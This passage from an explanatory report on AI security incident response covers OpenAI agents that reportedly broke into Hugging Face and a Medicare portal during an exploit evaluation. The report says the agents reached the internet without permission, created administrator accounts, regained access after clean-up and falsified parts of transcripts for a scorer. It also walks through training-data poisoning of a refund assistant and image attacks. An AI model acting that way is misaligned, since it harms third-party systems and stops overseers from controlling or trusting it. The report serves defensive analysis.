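| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutting down the activity | Preserve the model's weights, and pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify owners of every exploited system, even if it was not the final target |

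The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They add that companies using such agents may also find the practices relevant. Much of the document goes beyond what the retailer's assistant needs, because the assistant does short, predictable jobs.

The agencies' test is whether an AI system is the target of an incident or its source. In an SI control incident, the system is the source, and the incident by definition involves actions that nobody instructed. Harm from prompt injection falls outside that category because the agent followed an instruction from someone who wasn't entitled to give it.

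This distinction matters most after the first hour, because the SOC would start by disabling the refund tool in either case. After an injection, the SOC looks for the attacker's text and closes the route it came through. A control incident involves no such text, so the cause may lie in the training, the task or the working environment, and every agent that shares them may act the same way. The agencies therefore tell operators to investigate similar agents and pause them.

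If an incident happens during training, the agencies want developers to recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect next time, a practice with no obvious counterpart in ordinary incident response. For example, a developer who penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating might teach it to cheat without mentioning it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. No outsider told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and longer technical report, both published on 26 August, give the following dates.

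| 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 27 June | Caused a security alert during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff investigated and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded an internal software server they had broken into | Responders took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
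| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and contact with one another | OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Caused another alert at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym, linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
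| 21 July | | OpenAI announced its responsibility |

The two companies made the connection through ordinary investigative work. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

OpenAI then shut down far more than it had in early July. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work with the family of internal models involved and locked their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down another saved version it had since found. It also delayed its large training runs. OpenAI says it brings models back one workload at a time,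 with limits on network access and closer monitoring.

In early July, responders followed the standard sequence of containing the intrusion, preserving the server's storage, removing the exposed credentials and rebuilding from a clean start. Within about two days of the rebuild, the agents had re-established what the clean-up removed. OpenAI notes that these agents ran on a model trained during the weeks when the unauthorised messages and internet access were available. The clean-up had erased the messages but had not changed the model, much as deleting false tickets would not change the retailer's assistant.

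The 27 June decision is harder to judge. Suspicious network activity during a test of hacking skills may have looked like part of the test. But the responders had already linked it to agents exchanging messages, and OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know what those messages meant. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

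OpenAI's monitors now examine models' written reasoning and page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. Staff should pause the work by default unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with hindsight. The figure also doesn't measure how often the rule will interrupt harmless work.

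Independent researchers examined the agents but not OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates of its decisions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Two of the researchers work for METR, which studies the risks of AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research.

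The team also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, because they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read them. The records were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though it describes those agents as often unreliable. The US practices address such problems with evidence through tamper-resistant logs, human checks of the main facts, and a second opinion from models of a different family.

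### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website on 18 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The site held statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the site held no individual claims or medical histories, and that the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

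OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old records because of the Hugging Face attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the access and nearly four more to report it, a total of 84 days. It says it wanted to give a complete account but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

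The agency was also slow to respond. Staff read the email the next day but took until 15 September to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency. They did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* reports that the government has since switched off the portal and is moving its public data to newer systems.

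OpenAI took only nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect it with its own agents, and it informed Hugging Face the same day. The main reason it was faster than in the Medicare case is probably that Hugging Face noticed the attack and published an account, which OpenAI could compare with its own alerts. In the Medicare case, the victim hadn't noticed anything.

Notification laws might not have fixed this, because many apply only to certain sectors or kinds of data. The Coalition for Secure AI lists separate rules for personal data, banks, health records and critical infrastructure, and advises companies to ask a lawyer which ones apply. If the retailer's assistant leaked customers' addresses, privacy rules could require a report, but an improper refund might not trigger any of these rules.

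The EU's AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, this duty applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the duty may have little effect before then.

### Which parts of incident response carried over

Most of the practical steps carried over from conventional incident response. Revoking credentials, isolating machines, copying evidence and exchanging findings with a victim all worked in the Hugging Face case. The slow notification in Australia would have been just as bad if the intruder had been a human employee, and the remedies aren't specific to AI. Each organisation needs a security contact who reads messages promptly and a deadline for sending a first warning, even if it is incomplete. Japan's AI Safety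 Institute (Japan AISI) also presents its framework as an extension of existing incident response.

In an AI incident, cleaning the machines does not guarantee a clean system, because a model keeps what it learned even after its servers are rebuilt. When OpenAI restarted its tests in early July, it did not treat the model as part of the problem. Companies that train or fine-tune models therefore need someone on the response team who can say which version is safe to use. This supports the case for specialist staff, at least for incidents that affect the model's weights.

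Replaying an incident proves less for an AI system than for ordinary software, because repeating the test gives a probability, while ordinary software would often give a clear answer. Severity scales also need work. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories for safety and security incidents, and is now writing rules for when staff must escalate it.

The retailer can avoid much of this difficulty. An injected instruction leaves its model unchanged, so its existing SOC can handle most of the response with a switch to turn off the refund tool and a searchable index. The retailer would most need outside help with the poisoned dataset.

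### What companies would have to share

These conclusions rest on a few incidents, most of them described by the company at fault. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. The US agencies also invite voluntary reports of incidents and near misses.

To learn whether AI incidents require a different response, researchers would need each report to describe the harm and give the dates when the activity began, the first alert arrived, somebody decided to act, the activity stopped and the victim learned of it. Each report should also state what the responders deleted, restored or retrained, and whether the problem came back within, say, six months. Researchers could then compare poisoned models that companies retrained with those they tried to repair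 in other ways, and check whether injection incidents last longer than ordinary break-ins at the same companies.

The reports would also need common definitions. Bot Mutiny says that OpenAI's model reached four Australian government systems in June, while Jose and Thomas describe one breach and three other sites that may have been affected. A database could count this as one to four incidents. Companies would also have to report how many agents they ran and for how long, because ten incidents in a million runs is a much lower rate than ten in a thousand.

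Privacy rules make incidents harder to report because somebody must remove personal data from prompts before sharing them. Undiscovered incidents are a bigger obstacle to reporting. OpenAI found the Medicare access only because another attack made it search its old records, so companies that never search may appear to have the fewest incidents. Reports should state which past activity a company has reviewed, and how.

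## Can one set of tools protect the whole pipeline?

OpenAI found the Medicare access two months later because it had kept its old records. The retailer would need similar records from every stage of its pipeline, but those records are likely to be spread over several tools that different teams bought. Some vendors offer to replace such tools with a single platform, but whether that would help depends on what the tools have to do together.

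### What end-to-end protection requires

An attack can start at one stage and do its damage at another, as when false ratings lead to a wrong refund months later. To protect the whole pipeline, the retailer's tools have to do seven things between them:

1. List every dataset, model, library, service and credential.
2. Link each answer to the versions of the model, instructions and data behind it.
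3. Check data, code and models before they move to the next stage. A valid signature isn't enough, because an old model with a known weakness still has one. OpenSSF recommends using version control to stop updates from installing such a model.
4. Record prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls while the system runs.
5. Limit actions with ordinary software outside the model, such as a cap on refunds.
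6. Let responders act at every stage. Someone who finds poisoned data may have to cancel a training run, withdraw two models and clean an index on the same afternoon.
7. Protect the security tools themselves. In the LiteLLM case, the attackers got in through a scanner.

### One wrongful refund, traced backwards

Suppose the assistant refunds $85 for worn boots that the customer bought seven months ago, although the policy allows returns only within 30 days. An accountant notices the payment, and a SOC analyst has to find out why it happened.

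The payment record includes a conversation identifier, so the analyst opens the conversation. The customer asked politely for his money back. The retrieved documents contain no hidden instruction. The assistant had the correct returns policy in its prompt but agreed to the refund anyway.

The conversation record lists version 9 of the model. The file on the serving machine has the same hash as the one in the registry, so nobody swapped it. An engineer then sends the customer's prompt to versions 8 and 9, 100 times each, with the refund tool connected to a dummy account. Version 9 issues a refund 40 times and version 8 never does, so version 9 introduced the fault.

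According to the registry, version 9 was trained on one month of conversations that version 8 was not. In 60 of them, the assistant agreed to refund worn footwear and the customer gave it the top rating. All 60 came from 12 accounts opened in the same week, and each account had reached the retailer's cap of five conversations.

Finally, the analyst traces the bad data forward and finds that a model that drafts emails for staff was also trained on it. That model needs repair too, although nobody has complained about it.

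The search depends on seven records, and it fails in a different way without each of them.

| Missing record | Where the trail breaks |
|---|---|
| Conversation identifier in the payment record | The analyst knows that the assistant paid, but not in which of the day's conversations |
| Documents as the assistant read them | Somebody may have planted an instruction and deleted it afterwards |
| Model version | The engineer doesn't know which version to test |
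| Hash of the approved file | A swapped file looks the same as a badly trained model |
| The previous model and its dataset | Nobody can tell when the fault began |
| Account behind each training conversation | The team can delete the boot conversations but can't find what else those accounts supplied |
| List of models trained on each dataset | The email model keeps the fault |

A search that needs all seven records can fail often even if each one is usually available. If each has a 90% chance of being available when the analyst needs it, and the gaps are unrelated, the search succeeds only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). At 99% each, it succeeds 93% of the time.

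OpenSSF recommends an open-source tool called GUAC for searches like these. GUAC collects build records and inventories into one graph. Engineers can use it to trace a bad prediction to the dataset behind it, or to list the models that need retraining when a data source turns out to be malicious. However, the graph shows only which data a model learned from, not which examples changed a particular answer. To confirm that the 60 conversations were the cause, the retailer would have to retrain the model without them and send the same prompt another 100 times.

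Good records wouldn't have stopped the payment either. A refund program that compared the purchase date with the returns policy would have rejected it, even if the retailer never found the false ratings. A release test that included a late return would probably have caught version 9 before any customer used it.

### The gaps in current tools

OpenSSF's guide lists nearly 40 tools, specifications and reference works for the nine stages of a model's lifecycle. Only SLSA, a framework for recording how software is built, is listed for all nine, and those records can't block a hostile prompt or a refund. A company that used only the guide's suggestions would therefore need to combine several.

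Even the combination would leave gaps. Dependency-Check and Dependency-Track scan a product's libraries for known flaws. They could warn the retailer about a vulnerable charting library but would not flag the 60 boot conversations. OpenSSF says they fall short on model weights, the origin of training data and resistance to hostile inputs.

Source code scanners have a similar weakness. OpenSSF thinks the scanners' usual rules may miss an unsafe method of saving a model because they were not written for machine learning.

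The gaps begin before anyone writes code. Threat Dragon helps a team diagram how data moves through a planned system and mark where attacks could occur, but it needs extensions to represent training pipelines accurately. Without tools designed for machine learning, a team might forget to plan checks on the models it downloads, and a backdoor in one could reach customers. OpenSSF also finds that OWASP's SAMM assessment framework does not cover continuous training or the risks of deployed models.

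Data labels are another weak point. OpenSSF wants companies to give each data source a trust level and separate the sources by level. It admits that this gets harder as datasets grow more varied. At the retailer, a single export job could mistakenly merge employees' replies with customer-rated conversations and lose the label that distinguishes them.

OpenSSF published these judgements in August 2025. It based them on its own analysis of open-source tools and did not test how many attacks each tool stops. Developers may have closed some of the gaps since then, and commercial products may cover others.

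### A trial on pedestrian detection

Zhang and colleagues measured what a combination of defences can achieve by applying their SecMLOps framework to pedestrian detection. They used 2,975 street photographs for training and 500 for validation, all taken in German cities.

They tried three attacks. The first poisoned the training data by moving the marked position of a pedestrian, with a probability of 10%, to something else in the picture, such as a tree or a streetlight. The other two altered the photographs that the finished model had to examine. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the model's error:

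altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

Here ε sets the size of the change, and the gradient measures how the error changes with each pixel. DeepFool, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong answer.

The researchers combined four defences against these attacks. They mixed pieces of different photographs during training, stopped training when results on the validation set no longer improved, included deliberately altered images in the training data, and used distillation to produce a more robust model. The table gives the miss rate, which here is the share of reasonably large and visible pedestrians that the system failed to find. The researchers averaged it over nine settings that allowed different numbers of false detections.

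| Attack | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned training data | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences helped against every attack, but they raised the miss rate by 1.5 percentage points on clean data. On poisoned data, they lowered it by 8.9 points. If *p* is the chance that somebody has poisoned the data in this way, the defences reduce the expected miss rate only when 8.9*p* is greater than 1.5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 14%. For the combined image attack, the threshold is about 4% of images. An operator might use the defences even when attacks are much less likely than this, because a system that suddenly misses twice as many people is more dangerous than one that is always slightly worse.

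Stronger defences have greater drawbacks. In a separate comparison, doubling the size of the alterations used in training raised the miss rate from 16.35% to 23.65%, compared with 11.3% with no defences. Training also took 450 passes through the data to settle, up from 290 with no defences.

The protected system took 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 11 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues measured these times on a data-centre accelerator, and the delay could be longer on a car's own computer. They suggest storing the model's weights at lower precision, which reduced the extra time from 15–20% to 8% and kept 94% of the protection.

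These results support combining defences within training, but they provide little evidence about protecting a whole pipeline. The framework specifies ten security controls, and the attack experiments tested methods for only two of them, adversarial training and input validation. The experiments did not include attempts to steal a login, forge a signature or delete an audit log. Adding more layers did not always help, since two of the training methods together sometimes did as well as the full set or better. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their settings could be counterproductive in other fields. They did not test prompt injection, which the retailer's assistant faces.

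### One platform or several specialist tools

Soldjalali, an executive at the security company Darktrace, argues for a single platform by comparing AI with cloud computing. Companies first bought separate cloud security tools to check configurations, monitor running programs and manage identities, and larger platforms gradually absorbed them. Used alone, a configuration checker misses an attack in progress, and a tool that monitors running programs misses the weakness that let the attacker in. He expects AI security to consolidate the same way.

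Darktrace sells such a platform, but others see the problem too. Patel and colleagues say the risks at each stage grow when organisations combine platforms without common standards. They also find that most surveys of machine learning security treat the stages as independent, although an early design decision can affect risks at later stages.

One platform would also reduce the retailer's integration work. If seven tools all exchange records directly, engineers may have to maintain 21 connections, one for each pair. A platform makes most of these connections itself. But the retailer could instead send all seven tools' records to its SIEM system, which would require only seven connections.

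An advantage of specialist tools is that a company can replace a bad one. The pickle scanners that Qin and colleagues tested, for example, differed enormously in how many harmless files they flagged. If a platform came with a poor scanner, the customer would have to keep it or pay for another. Separate tools may also miss different things, whereas a platform that uses the same classifier on training data and live messages could miss the same wording in both places.

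A platform that protects the whole pipeline is also an attractive target, because it may need to read the training data, approve models and disable tools. An intruder who took it over would gain more than the LiteLLM attackers got from one scanner.

With either choice, the retailer can limit the damage from a compromised security tool. OpenSSF recommends installing tools from approved sources, patching them promptly and restricting staff access to them by role. The retailer should also restrict what each tool can reach. The model scanner can run on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and return only a pass or a fail. Monitoring tools can be allowed to add log entries but not delete them. The retailer must also decide what happens when a tool stops working. If the runtime filter crashes, the assistant could reasonably keep answering questions about opening hours but should not pay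 refunds.

Large security companies have been buying AI security specialists since 2024. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence that year, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. Protect AI already had tools for three stages of the pipeline before the purchase. OpenSSF's guide lists its open-source tools for checking notebooks, model files and messages to language models. But owning all three tools doesn't ensure that a warning from the notebook checker reaches the people who watch live messages.

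Soldjalali suggests ways for buyers to test whether products work together. One is to trigger an alert in one tool and see whether the others become stricter without an analyst's help. Another is to fix a weakness, deliberately reintroduce it, and see whether the system detects it. The retailer could also plant the 60 boot conversations in a copy of its pipeline and ask each vendor to trace the refund, find both affected models and withdraw them. Published tests of scanners and filters can't replace this exercise, because they usually compare one kind of tool at a time and often come from the developer of one of the tools.

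The retailer would probably do best with several tools that use the same identifiers for conversations, models and datasets, and with the records kept in a store it controls. It could then change vendors without losing its audit trail. A company with a very small security team might reasonably prefer a single platform, provided it can export all its records.

### Who can see and fix what

The retailer's choice of tools also depends on who holds the model. For its assistant, it could rent a model through a programming interface (API), fine-tune a downloaded one as it does now, or train one from scratch.

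| | Rented through an API | Downloaded and fine-tuned | Trained in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the original training data? | The provider | The lab that trained the model, plus anyone it shares the data with | The retailer |
| Who can scan or hash the weights? | The provider | The retailer | The retailer |
| Who can record retrieved documents and tool calls? | The retailer | The retailer | The retailer |
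| Who can remove a fault learned in training? | The provider, though the retailer can change models | The retailer for its own fine-tuning, the lab for the original training | The retailer |
| Who sets the refund limit? | The retailer | The retailer | The retailer |

As the retailer moves from renting a model to training its own, it controls more of the pipeline but also has more to protect. If it rents, it doesn't need to scan the model's weights or protect them from theft. If it trains its own, it has to check every data source and secure the training machines as well.

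The boot refund would be harder to investigate with a rented model. The analyst could still find the conversation and the model name the provider reported. But if the fault came from the provider's training, only the provider could trace it to the data. If the provider had also withdrawn the older version, the engineer could not compare it with the newer one. Refund limits and logs of tool calls remain the retailer's responsibility in all three cases, so the retailer should set these up first.

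ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, assigns duties by role. A *developer* creates or adapts a model or system, a *system operator* deploys or maintains one, and a *data custodian* controls the permissions and integrity of the data. One company can have several roles. By these definitions, the retailer is both a developer and an operator when it fine-tunes a model. It is probably still a developer when it rents a model, because it builds the system around it.

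The standard gives customers a useful list of things to request in a contract. Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and must publish hashes for any model components they release to others. They should also share their test findings and offer versioned APIs, so that operators can evaluate a change before it affects their customers. Operators have their own duties, such as repeating evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the retailer can't rely only on the lab's published scores.

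### What ETSI and the EU require

ETSI (2025) announced the technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025, with 13 principles, broken down into 72 more detailed ones, for five phases of an AI system's life. ETSI adopted its successor, the European standard EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

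The standard covers much of what the retailer needs for end-to-end protection. It requires version control and an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, and an inventory that shows how assets depend on one another. An AI system may have only the permissions it needs on other systems. Companies must log what the system and its users do, and prepare and test plans for incidents and recovery.

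However, ETSI distinguishes between what a company "shall" do to conform and what it "should" do. It requires companies to keep logs, but only recommends that they analyse them for attacks and make sure they can restore a known good state. A company could therefore conform without anyone reading its logs. ETSI also doesn't explicitly require a record of which model version produced each answer, so even a company that conforms might be unable to investigate the boot refund beyond the conversation.

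The EU's AI Act is law, but Article 15, as adopted in 2024, covers only high-risk systems. It requires them to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article names no products, so a provider could meet it with one platform or several tools.

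The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have EU safety rules.

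From August 2025, Article 55 of the original Act required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A retailer that rents such a model can't inspect those protections, but it can ask the provider for evidence of them.

The retailer's complaints assistant is probably not a high-risk system, since handling complaints about boots isn't among the fields Cuatrecasas lists. If the retailer adapted the same model to sort job applications, it would probably have to meet Article 15 from December 2027. ETSI refers to the Act when it defines its roles but doesn't claim that following the standard satisfies Article 15, so the retailer would have to check the two sets of requirements separately.
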